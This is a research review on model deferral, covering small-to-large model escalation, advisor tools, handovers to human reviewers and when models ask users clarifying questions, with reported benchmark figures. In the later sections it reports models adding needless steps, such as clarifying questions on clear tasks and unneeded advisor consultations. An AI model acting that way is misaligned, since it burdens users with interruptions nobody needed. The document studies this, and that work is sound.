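Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out the stopping problem for a small model that can hand over to a large one partway through an answer. The method, Bayesian self-escalation, keeps a running estimate of the chance that the small model's finished answer will be right. The estimate starts at the model's overall success rate, say 60%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Each new signal, such as next-token entropy, changes the odds. A signal that is twice as common in failures as in successes halves the odds to 0.75 to 1, or a 43% chance. Another such signal lowers the chance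 to 27%.

The system learns from labelled runs how often each signal appears in successful and failed runs. The update assumes that signals are independent given the outcome, which Shaikh acknowledges is false for real text.

If the only choice were to hand over now or finish alone, the small model should hand over when

$$b_t < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\,\kappa}{L},$$

where $b_t$ is its estimated chance of success at step t of T, q is the large model's chance of success, γ is the cost of handing over, L is the cost of a wrong answer and κ is the cost of each further step. With L = 1 and free steps, this is the earlier rule for single decisions. Shaikh proves that the best policy when the model can also ask later is still a threshold on $b_t$, but one that can change from step to step.

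Shaikh simulated 40,000 queries with answers of 40 tokens each. The small model is right 60% of the time and the large one 90%. The penalties are 0.15 for handing over, 0.002 for each token and 1 for a wrong answer.

| Rule | Accuracy | Computing cost | Cost including errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
| Large model alone | 90.1% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Hand over now or never | 93.4% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
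| Finish the answer, then check confidence | 95.9% | 0.140 | 0.181 |
| Constant threshold, tuned | 95.8% | 0.111 | 0.153 |
| Best changing threshold | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

The now-or-never rule starts with a threshold of 0.83, well above the initial 60%, so it sends 62% of queries to the large model at the first token. The best schedule keeps the threshold below about 0.1 until the last token, where it jumps to 0.75, because waiting for another token loses so little. But a tuned constant threshold does almost as well. This may not hold in long tasks, because the simulation assumes the large model is right 90% of the time, no matter how late it is called or how hard the query is. The same assumption explains how the two models together can beat either one alone.

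Bad estimates did far more damage than using a simple threshold did. When Shaikh gave 30% of the failing answers the signals of successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of queries handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, because those failures looked like successes.

Shaikh also tested the method on 257 short programming tasks, using Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model alone solved 62.3% of the tasks, and the larger solved 80.9%. A simple classifier estimated the chance of success from running averages of three token-level signals. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 early in the answer to 0.76 at the end, so evidence built up along the way. With a constant threshold of 0.5, the system handed 37% of tasks to the larger model, on average 29% of the way through, and solved 74.7% overall. Handing over the same share at random would have solved about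 69%.

A conventional cascade generated 21,273 tokens to reach 75% accuracy, compared with 14,841 for the system that could interrupt the small model. This 30% saving counts both models' tokens equally, though the large model has almost five times as many parameters. The saving in computation is probably smaller, because a rule that acts on weaker evidence is likely to call the large model more often. Shaikh did not test the changing threshold on real models. The large model started every task from scratch, so a bad start by the small model could not affect its work.

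### Deferring one action at a time

An agent can hand over to a stronger model for a single step. In *ReDAct*, the small model reasons about each step and then picks a command from a list. If its uncertainty about the command is above a threshold, the large model reasons about the step from scratch and picks the command instead. The small model takes over again at the next step.

To choose an uncertainty score, the paper tested how well different scores predicted GPT-5.2's labels of 2,411 steps by Qwen3-80B as useful or not. The average entropy of the command's tokens had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.60 for the average entropy of the reasoning. Semantic entropy, which takes more compute because it requires sampling several commands, had an AUROC of 0.67. In the main tests, perplexity gave the best results.

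The main test used 400 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation with a limit of 50 steps per task. A typical task is to find an object, heat it and put it somewhere.

| Who chooses the actions | Tasks completed | Calls to GPT-5.2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | 0 | $9 |
| Qwen3-80B, with random deferral | 77.0% | 1,487 | $14 |
| Qwen3-80B, with deferral by perplexity | 80.8% | 1,447 | $16 |
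| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 9,898 | $45 |

The pair matched GPT-5.2 at about a third of the cost, but random deferral accounts for most of the gain. Deferring by perplexity added another 3.8 points, and chance could explain that lead, given the standard deviations of 1.1 and 2.6 points. However, the paper reports that deferring by uncertainty beat random deferral for every pair of models in both environments. In MiniGrid, a game about fetching a key and opening a door, deferring by perplexity raised Qwen3-80B's success rate from 85.5% to 95.0%, while random deferral reached 93.0% with more calls. GPT-5.2 alone reached 99.0%, so the pair did not match it in this game.

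In ALFWorld, deferral by perplexity called GPT-5.2 mostly late in the task, because the small model's perplexity rose as it got deeper into a bad course of action. Late calls included more history, so the average call used about 2,900 input tokens, compared with 2,200 for random deferral. This made deferral by perplexity cost $2 more despite making slightly fewer calls. The perplexity threshold triggers a call only after problems have developed, and doesn't account for how much the call can still help.

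### Asking for advice instead of handing over

The stronger model can also give advice and leave the work to the cheaper one. Anthropic's advisor tool, released in April 2026, works like this:

1. The cheaper model, called the executor, decides to consult and calls the tool. It doesn't write a question.
2. Anthropic's server sends the whole transcript to the stronger model, including every action and result so far.
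3. The stronger model writes a plan or correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens long. It cannot take any actions itself.
4. The executor reads the advice and continues.

The executor decides for itself when to ask for help, rather than deferring based on a confidence threshold. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 as executor with Opus 4.6 as advisor scored 41.2% on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult web research questions, compared with 19.7% for Haiku alone. The pair scored 29% lower than Sonnet 4.6 alone, which implies about 58% for Sonnet, but cost 85% less per task.

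Sonnet 4.6 with the same advisor scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems in nine languages, and cost 11.9% less per task. An expensive advisor can reduce the total cost if its plan saves the executor enough wasted steps. But the two setups also differed in other ways. Sonnet alone used adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to reason before answering, while Sonnet with the advisor had thinking turned off and used a special prompt. The advisor may not be the only cause of the higher score or the lower cost.

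Anthropic's documentation states that the benefit shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's. Haiku gained far more than Sonnet in the launch results, which fits this, but the two gains come from different benchmarks. In a later result with newer models, Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its advisor came within 10% of Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, at 63% of the price, according to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* puts the score at about 92% of Fable 5's, with roughly one consultation per task. How much the advice contributed depends on Sonnet 5's score without an advisor.

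### Timing the request

For programming, Anthropic recommends that the executor read a few relevant files, consult the advisor before writing anything, and, on difficult tasks, consult it again after running tests. In its suggested prompt, Anthropic tells the executor that most of the value comes from the first call, "before the approach crystallizes". This resembles the best plan in the bug-fixing example, where the agent gathers some evidence but asks for help before the wrong approach has done much damage.

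Late calls also cost more because the advisor rereads the transcript on each call, as Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* explains. If an advisor costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and writes 1,600 tokens including its reasoning, a call costs 9 cents with a transcript of 10,000 tokens and 54 cents with one of 100,000. Developers can store the processed transcript between calls, but Anthropic estimates that this saves money only with about three or more calls per conversation.

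Executors don't always ask for advice at the right time. Anthropic tested a short reminder, sent before the executor's second turn if the executor had not yet consulted the advisor. It also tested a prompt that required the executor to consult the advisor before its first change to any file.

| Intervention | Executor or workload | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Haiku 4.5 | About +7 |
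| Reminder | Sonnet | No measurable effect |
| Reminder | Opus | Slightly negative |
| Reminder | Tasks where the first call normally came at turn 7 or later | −3 to −4 |
| Required consultation | Haiku 4.5, programming | About +7.5 |
| Required consultation | Haiku 4.5, web research | About −4 |
| Required consultation | Opus, mixed tasks | Roughly zero |

Of the runs that received the reminder, 98% with Haiku and 74% with Sonnet consulted the advisor immediately. If the executor had not yet read the problem properly, the advisor had little information to use, and the early call could replace a better-timed later one. Anthropic reports the drop of 3 to 4 points only as a correlation, so the early reminder may not be its sole cause.

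On programming tasks, telling Haiku to ask for help at a fixed checkpoint worked better than letting it choose when to ask. The prompt that added the checkpoint also changed other instructions, so the checkpoint may not explain all of the improvement. For Opus, a similar checkpoint raised scores by 7 to 10 points on tasks where the model had been consulting too rarely, but it also caused needless consultations on tasks that required no planning.

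## What changes when queries are deferred to people?

A stronger model answers within seconds at a listed price, and a developer can run it on every training query. People work limited hours, get tired and differ in skill, and few training sets record what a particular person would have answered. Each of these differences changes the deferral loss. If reviewer j receives query x while b other queries are waiting, the loss becomes

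$$L = \mathbb{1}[h(x) \neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[r=0] + \big(\mathbb{1}[m_j \neq y] + c + \kappa(b)\big)\,\mathbb{1}[r=j],$$

where $m_j$ is the reviewer's answer, c is the price of the reviewer's time and κ(b) is the cost of the delay. Deferring to reviewer j is worthwhile when

$$p_j(x, w) - p_M(x) > c + \kappa(b),$$

where $p_j(x, w)$ is the reviewer's chance of being right after a workload of w.

Suppose the model has an 80% chance of being right, and deferring is worthwhile only if the reviewer's chance is more than 10 percentage points higher. Deferring to a fresh reviewer with a 95% chance is then worthwhile, but deferring to the same reviewer late in a shift, when that chance has fallen to 85%, is not. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) trains a rule of this kind for images. The rule accounts for the person's cumulative workload and keeps their share of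 the work between a lower and an upper limit.

The term with $m_j$ is unknown for queries that nobody reviewed, and a deployed system gets reviews only for the queries it defers.

### Limited reviewers and growing queues

Suppose 100 queries arrive per hour and the reviewers can handle ten. A review would raise the chance of a right answer by 0.6 on five queries, by 0.4 on another ten and by 0.05 on the rest. With a fee of 0.1, a rule that ignores waiting defers 15 queries per hour. After eight hours, 40 are waiting, which is four hours of work for the reviewers. The best ten reviews each hour cover the five queries with a gain of 0.6 and five of those with a gain of 0.4, so the limit on reviews raises the effective threshold for deferral from 0.1 to 0.4.

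A team with some spare capacity can still have long queues, because queries arrive in bunches. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and review times, a team that can finish ten reviews per hour takes 30 minutes on average to return a query when it receives eight per hour, one hour when it receives nine, and two hours when it receives 9.5.

Saketos and colleagues therefore let the deferral threshold fall as the queue grows. In their simulations, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting query costs 0.03 per round. The reviewers finish a query in 35% of rounds, so a query that joins behind b others takes about (b + 1)/0.35 rounds. These costs imply the following thresholds for the last query of a run:

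| Queries already waiting | Review plus waiting cost | Defer if the model's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.91 | 9% |

Earlier in the run the thresholds are lower, because a deferred query can also delay the ones that come after it.

The system also has to learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level, and only a review reveals whether an answer was right. If the first three reviewed answers at some level are right, a system that relies on the average will estimate 100% accuracy. It may then stop deferring at that level and never get the reviews that would correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm, KL-PBD, instead uses a cautious lower limit on accuracy, so it keeps requesting reviews until it has strong evidence that the model is reliable. In a run of 100,000 rounds, the limit is about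 1% after three right answers out of three, 50% after 20 out of 20, and 76% after 50 out of 50.

The experiments used small Qwen models, with agreement among 20 sampled answers as the confidence score. On two sets of maths problems, agreement was informative, and a simple rule that treated it as the true probability of being right did about as well as KL-PBD. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, agreement was nearly useless. Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers matched. On these questions, the simple rule's excess cost over the best policy was 20 to 65 times that of a less cautious version of KL-PBD. All the reviews were simulated, with experts who were always correct.

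To plan staffing, an operator has to count actual handovers. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a live test of a redesigned customer assistant with about 2,700 users. The share of replies that offered to connect the user to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, and the share that routed the user to a person on request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%. But the rate of actual handovers fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%, so the staff had almost as much work as before.

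### A cascade that ends with a person

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, add a person to a cascade of two models. Their main experiments use Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters:

1. The small model reasons in writing and answers.
2. The large model reads the answer and judges whether it is correct. The probability it gives to "yes", as a share of the total for "yes" and "no", is the raw confidence.
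3. A statistical model fitted to 100 labelled questions converts this into a probability that the answer is right, with a standard deviation that measures how uncertain the estimate is.
4. If the standard deviation is too high, the query goes to a person. Otherwise, the system returns the answer if its probability is above a threshold and calls the large model if it isn't.
5. If the large model answers, the system checks the standard deviation again and either returns the answer or calls a person.

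The system tries to minimise

$$R = P(\text{error without a handover}) + \lambda_c\,E[\text{computing cost}] + \lambda_a\,P(\text{handover}),$$

where $\lambda_a = 0.1$ and $\lambda_c = 0.00001$. The computing cost is the model's size in billions of parameters times the number of tokens, with each output token counted five times. By this formula, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads 200 tokens and writes 300 adds 8 × 1,700 × 0.00001 = 0.136 to the risk. A person adds only 0.1 and never makes a mistake. A real doctor would cost far more than a few hundred tokens from a small open model, so the experiments say little about when to call one.

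The test for deferring to a person is also questionable because it uses only the standard deviation. If the large model's answer has an estimated 30% chance of being right, with little uncertainty in that estimate, the system returns the answer, even though deferring would replace an expected loss of 0.7 with a penalty of 0.1.

After each handover, the system receives the correct answer and adds the question to its training data. It then adjusts its three thresholds by gradient descent, using smooth approximations of the yes-or-no decisions. The printed training formula replaces the error term with 1 minus the expected share of right answers from the models. This also counts every handover as an error, which raises its penalty from 0.1 to 1.1, more than the penalty for an answer that is certain to be wrong. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the updates would have discouraged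 handovers.

Fanconi and van der Schaar first tested the two models without a person. They measured how much accuracy the cascade gained per unit of extra computation, relative to moving every question from the small model to the large one. A positive figure means that the cascade was more efficient:

| Dataset | Small model checks its own answer | Large model checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | −4% ± 17 | +118% ± 16 |
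| ARC-Challenge | −5% ± 12 | +38% ± 14 |
| MedQA | −14% ± 9 | +6% ± 10 |
| MedMCQA | −5% ± 9 | −4% ± 9 |

The larger model's check helped on the school science questions but not clearly on the medical ones, where people would probably be most useful. In a simulation with handovers to people and 1,000 questions per dataset, the cascade had lower total risk than either model alone on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and MedMCQA, but the result for MedQA was unclear. The dataset's correct answers were used in place of a person's answers throughout. The NeurIPS version, *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making*, adds MMLU and reports higher accuracy at lower cost than single models in most cases.

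### Correcting an expert's answer before using it

Some of the mistakes experts make are predictable, and a system that defers to them can correct for these. Suppose a system's own temperature forecasts have an average squared error of 4. An expert's forecasts are 3 degrees too high on average, and random errors add 1 to the squared error, for a total of 10. With a fee of 1 for consulting the expert, the total loss is 11 if the system uses the expert's forecasts unchanged. If it subtracts 3 degrees from each of them, the squared error falls to 1 and the total loss to 2, half the loss from using its own forecasts.

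Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, learn such corrections while the system is running. If h is the system's own prediction and M is the expert's answer, the final prediction is

$$\hat{Y} = M + \Delta(M - h).$$

The system chooses the correction Δ before it requests the answer. In the experiments, Δ is a polynomial with terms up to the cube of the disagreement M − h, so it can remove a constant bias or change how much weight a large disagreement gets. The system learns one correction for each expert and another from all experts together, then blends the two according to how accurate each has been. The shared correction helps when a new expert arrives.

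The problem is similar to the one with unreviewed answers. While the system still corrects an expert's answers poorly, the expert seems worse than they would with better corrections, so the system may stop asking them and never learn to correct their answers better. Montreuil and colleagues therefore favour experts whose corrected answers could still prove good. On four test streams, their method had a lower combined total of errors and fees than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

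The method assumes that the system eventually receives the true outcome for every round, even when it didn't consult an expert. The method also requires numerical answers, so it could adjust a strict examiner's essay marks but not the examiner's written comments.

### Training on the expert's solutions

If an expert writes out a full solution, the model can learn from it and may need less help later. *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a group of language-model agents working on the same problem. In each round of its system, HILA, every agent endorses another agent's solution, writes a new one or defers to the expert.

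Training has two parts. The first is reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct result and subtracts a small penalty for writing a new solution and a larger one for deferring. Suppose a correct result earns 1 and the penalties are 0.05 and 0.20. If only the expert would be right, endorsing an existing solution earns 0, writing a new one earns −0.05 and deferring earns 0.80, so training favours deferral. If all three would give a correct result, they earn 1, 0.95 and 0.80, and training favours endorsing an existing solution. The second part is ordinary supervised training on the expert's solution whenever an agent defers.

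The table shows results with Llama 3 8B. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of decisions to defer.

| Training | GSM8K | AMC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2%, 29% | 33.3%, 24% | 68.3%, 19% |
| Rewards only | 88.4%, 26% | 32.5%, 20% | 70.5%, 15% |
| Rewards and expert solutions | 89.9%, 17% | 35.8%, 12% | 73.6%, 5% |

Most of the fall in deferral came after the agents began training on the expert's solutions. The model itself had improved, since its accuracy without help rose from 72.8% to 82.1% on GSM8K and from 58.0% to 61.6% on MMLU.

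HILA's expert was GPT-4o-mini, so the supervised part amounts to distillation from a stronger model. A person would take much longer to write each solution than to mark an answer right or wrong, and HILA's fixed penalty doesn't account for that time. The comparison with other groups of agents is uneven, because those groups had no access to GPT-4o-mini. On GSM8K, HILA already beat the best of them by about three points before training. The main comparisons also lack a baseline that defers to the same expert when confidence falls below a threshold.

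### Handing customers over to staff

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment at the e-commerce company Alibaba. In August 2024, the company randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent on standard requests while handling other chats themselves. The remaining workers handled all their chats without the agent. A monitoring program could hand a chat to the supervisor if the request was beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. Supervisors could also step in on their own initiative.

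Wang and colleagues matched each of the 11,069 chats that the agent started with a similar chat that a person had handled throughout. The differences were as follows:

| How the chat continued | Number of chats | Duration | Customers who returned within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program flagged a technical problem | 4,879 | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Program flagged frustration | 954 | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
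| Supervisor stepped in | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 points (uncertain) | −0.52 |
| No handover | 3,874 | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Workers could recover a chat after a technical failure, though it took longer. They did much worse when the program handed over a chat because it had detected frustration. In those chats they replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages, and made less effort to find information or propose solutions. Wang and colleagues think workers saw little chance of recovery because these handovers usually came late in the conversation.

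The expert's chance of success can thus depend on when the handover happens, unlike in Shaikh's simulation. But Alibaba only assigned workers at random; it didn't randomize the time or type of handover. Frustrated customers may have had harder problems that the matching didn't account for, so the experiment doesn't prove that earlier handovers would have fixed these chats.

Earlier handovers would also require a reliable way to detect frustration. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a model that questions customers and routes them to the right team. More than 90% of its handovers were appropriate, and it made more than 90% of those that were needed. However, the automated evaluation agreed with human ratings only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration, compared with 76% to 92% on more objective criteria.

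The experiment also raised supervisors' ratings by 0.09 points on chats that the AI agent took no part in and made those chats 1.8% shorter, apparently because the workers could give them more attention. A deferral loss that scores each query separately would not count this benefit.

### Whether to show the model's draft

The loss treats the reviewer's answer as fixed, but a reviewer who sees the model's draft may answer differently. Whether the draft helps can depend on which queries reach the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer is right 85% of the time without a draft, 98% with a correct draft and 75% with a wrong one. If 80% of drafts are correct, showing them raises the reviewer's accuracy to 93.4%. But a cascade defers the queries on which the model is least reliable. If only 40% of those drafts are correct, accuracy with drafts is 84.2%, slightly lower than without them. A trial on ordinary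 queries could therefore lead a team to show reviewers drafts that reduce accuracy on deferred queries.

The editors in Sarti and colleagues' study overlooked some errors, but people also make errors in their own translations, so we can't tell from this whether the editors would have done better without a draft.

The best display may also differ between reviewers. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* presents Modiste, a system that learns which kind of help to show each person. In experiments with 80 people, the options included a language model's output, a classifier's prediction and expert consensus. If everyone benefits from the same kind of help, Modiste does as well as always showing that kind.

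## When should a model ask the user a question before answering?

A system that defers to a stronger model or a specialist gets back an answer, while one that asks the user gets back a clearer request. Someone who types "book me a hotel in Cambridge" may know nothing about hotels there but knows the dates, the budget and which Cambridge they mean. Even a stronger model can't work these out from the request. The model that asked still has to write the answer, so a question is useful only if the reply helps that model answer better.

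### Not knowing what the user wants and not knowing the answer

On the earlier question about "Gimme Shelter", a model can hesitate between Merry Clayton and Lisa Fischer because it can't tell whether the user means the recording or the tour, or because it doesn't know who sang. If Z is the reading of the question and Y the answer, the entropy of the model's answers splits into two parts:

$$H(Y) = I(Y;Z) + H(Y \mid Z).$$

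$H(Y \mid Z)$ is the average entropy that remains once the reading is fixed. The other term, $I(Y;Z)$, is the part that a clarifying question can remove. In these invented cases, each reading is equally likely whenever the model is unsure of it:

| What the model doesn't know | Its answers | Total entropy | Removed by asking | Left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which performance the user means | Clayton 50%, Fischer 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
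| Who sang | Clayton 50%, Fischer 50% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Which performance, and who sang on tour | Clayton 50%, Fischer 25%, another name 25% | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |

The top two rows have the same confidence and the same entropy, so a threshold on either treats them alike, but the model should ask a question only in the first. To tell them apart, a system can write out each reading of the user's question as a full question and sample answers to each. If the answers agree within a reading and differ between readings, it should ask the user.

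This works only if the system generates both readings. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, note that language models often assume one reading and answer directly. A model that always takes the question to be about the recording will name Merry Clayton every time, so the entropy of its answers will be zero and give no sign that it should ask.

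### The value of a question

Suppose a request has two readings with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the model can answer correctly under either. If it answers at once, it picks the likelier reading and succeeds 60% of the time. If it asks first, it succeeds 95% of the time, because a few replies are unclear. Asking also takes the user's time and patience, and team utility subtracts 0.15 for this human effort. Asking is therefore worth 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80, compared with 0.60 for answering at once, so the model should ask. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, answering at once is worth 0.90 and is the better choice. In this example, the model should ask when the likelier reading has a probability below 0.80.

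The result also depends on the model's knowledge, the user's behaviour and the harm that a wrong guess does:

| Readings | Other conditions | Answer at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | None | 0.60 | **0.80** |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | None | **0.90** | 0.80 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | Model knows the answer only 40% of the time, even when the reading is clear | **0.24** | 0.23 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 65% of users can't answer the question, so the model has to guess | **0.60** | 0.57 |
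| 0.6 and 0.4 | 25% of users leave instead of replying | **0.60** | 0.56 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | A wrong guess does damage worth 3 successes | 0.60 | **0.65** |

The case in the fourth row is realistic. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) tested clarifying questions on 518 research requests, with a simulated user who could reply only if the hidden purpose of the request specified the answer. Between 60% and 70% of the questions got no usable reply. The rate was highest for questions about the user's region, at 75% to 87%, yet one model asked about the region almost half the time.

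Giving each possible answer often takes less effort than asking. For the singer, the model can give both names in one sentence. A question is more useful when each answer would be long, or when the model is about to take an action it can't undo.

### Scoring a question by the answers it leads to

Developers usually train assistants on people's preferences between two possible next replies. A complete answer tends to look better than a question, because the benefit of the question comes a turn later. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why models seldom ask, and they score each question by what happens next:

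1. They take a query for which human annotators found several correct answers, and treat each answer as the one that a different simulated user wants.
2. The model proposes six clarifying questions.
3. A simulator writes each user's reply to each question.
4. A second model reads the query, the question and the reply, and gives a final answer.
5. The question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted.
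6. Training makes high-scoring questions more likely than low-scoring ones. The method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from pairs of better and worse outputs.

In the singer example, "Do you mean the recording or the tour?" would score 1, because both users get the right name. "Do you mean the Rolling Stones song?" would score 0.5, because both users say yes and the model gives them the same name. A direct answer would also score 0.5. A version of the model that can choose between asking and answering learns not to ask the useless question, because ties go to the direct answer.

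Zhang and colleagues tested three small models on 1,960 search questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The F1 score combines the share of reference answers the system finds with the share of its answers that are right.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, with a standard reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
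| Always ask, scored by later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Ask or answer, scored by later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Looking a turn ahead added 4.4 to 5.6 points over the standard reward model, which had learned from preferences between single replies. But asking also helped on questions with only one correct answer, where there should be nothing to clarify. On these questions, Llama 2's F1 was 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 when it asked first, possibly because the simulated user knows the answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded the simulated user's replies that contained the answer word for word, but a reply can still give hints that a real user who doesn't know the answer couldn't give.

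Deciding when to ask proved harder than deciding what to ask. The Llama 2 model that could either ask or answer asked on 56% of questions and scored 24.3, while asking on a random 56% scored 23.4. Choosing at random between the separate always-ask and always-answer models, in the same proportions, would have scored about 28. The combined model therefore seems to have lost more from worse questions and answers than it gained from choosing when to ask.

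A separate classifier identified ambiguous questions more accurately (59.0% against 53.7%), but the resulting F1 was slightly lower, at 23.9. This fits the third row of the table of values above, where the model knows too little for a question to be worth asking.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

Reinforcement learning for dialogue predates today's assistants. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2016 that used long-term rewards to train open-ended conversation, and a 2017 agent that learned to help users find information. Newer methods apply reinforcement learning to language models that write their own questions.

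Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the look-ahead to several turns. After the model drafts a reply, GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a hidden goal, and the two continue the conversation for a few turns. The reward for the reply is the average, over several such continuations, of

$$R = S - \min(\lambda\,T,\,1) + J,$$

where S is the quality of the final result, T is the number of tokens in the conversation, λ sets the penalty for length, and J is a language model's rating from 0 to 1 of how engaging the conversation was. A useful question can earn a high reward although it solves nothing by itself, and a needless one makes the conversation longer. The reward for engagement could still favour questions that the task doesn't need.

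Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with the same model before training, with and without a prompt that told it to ask questions:

| Task and measure | Untrained | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing documents (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming (problems solved) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths (problems solved) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The headline gain of 18.5% is the average relative improvement over the prompted model. In points, the gains are 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0.

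Training also made the model ask more when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions about short texts, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions and 28% of the clear ones, compared with 15% and 4% for GPT-4o. Which model's behavior is better depends on how much a clarifying question burdens the user.

Acikgoz and colleagues reward each question directly. Their model reasons in one marked field and asks its question in another. One part of the reward checks this format, and the other is a language model's rating of the question for qualities such as relevance and clarity. Whether the conversation achieves its goal doesn't affect the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on invented dialogues about bookings, then tested it with a simulated customer:

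| System | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| Trained to imitate example dialogues | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| DPO | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompt only | 44.1% | 6.3 |

SpeakRL improves on the untrained model by 20.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 80%. (The abstract gives 20.14 points, which doesn't match the paper's table.) But DPO gained almost as much, and the 0.4-point difference is well within the reported variation. DPO learned from pairs of dialogues with the same goal, one that succeeded after a clarifying question and one that failed without asking one. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on that contrast, with reinforcement learning adding little.

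The test also closely resembles the training. Acikgoz and colleagues drew both from the same collection of dialogues, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training examples, rated the questions and played the customer. A reply gets full marks for format only if it contains a question, and the reward does not penalize unnecessary questions, which they list as a limitation.

*CLEAT* (2026) presents a newer method and reports results for both kinds of mistake. Its agent asked on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask 84.0% of the time across vague and complete instructions. Other methods that asked at similar rates were much less accurate, so the rate alone is not enough to judge how well a method decides when to ask.

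### How often do current agents ask?

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from tasks that agents could normally complete, then gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table shows how often three models asked questions and how many tasks they solved, without and with the tool, in at least one of three attempts. MCP-Atlas tests the use of online tools and SWE-Bench Pro tests programming.

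| Model | MCP-Atlas: attempts with a question | MCP-Atlas: solved without, with | SWE-Bench Pro: attempts with a question | SWE-Bench Pro: solved without, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

GPT-5.2 asked questions on nearly every MCP-Atlas attempt, although agents could infer the missing detail in a fifth of the tasks. Among attempts with questions, a language model reviewer found needless questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's and too little clarification in 31% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Sonnet gained as much as GPT-5.2 on MCP-Atlas with fewer questions, but on SWE-Bench Pro it rarely asked and gained nothing.

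Pu and colleagues also changed what they told Sonnet about the user. Over 300 attempts, it asked 124 questions when told the user was a busy executive, and 266 when told the user was sitting beside it waiting to help. It completed an average of 56.0% of each task in the first case and 64.9% in the second, compared with 39.3% without questions. Going from no questions to 124 therefore added about 40 percentage points of one task per question, and going from 124 to 266 added about 19 per extra question. An operator who considers an interruption as bad as losing 30 points of a task should prefer the busy-executive instruction.

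How often a model asks the user a question can vary greatly with the instructions and the selection of tasks. On tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts, Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested the same models on tasks from the same benchmark and found the same order but lower rates of 52%, 23% and 0%. GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a task on average, while information about the goal was most useful at about 10%.

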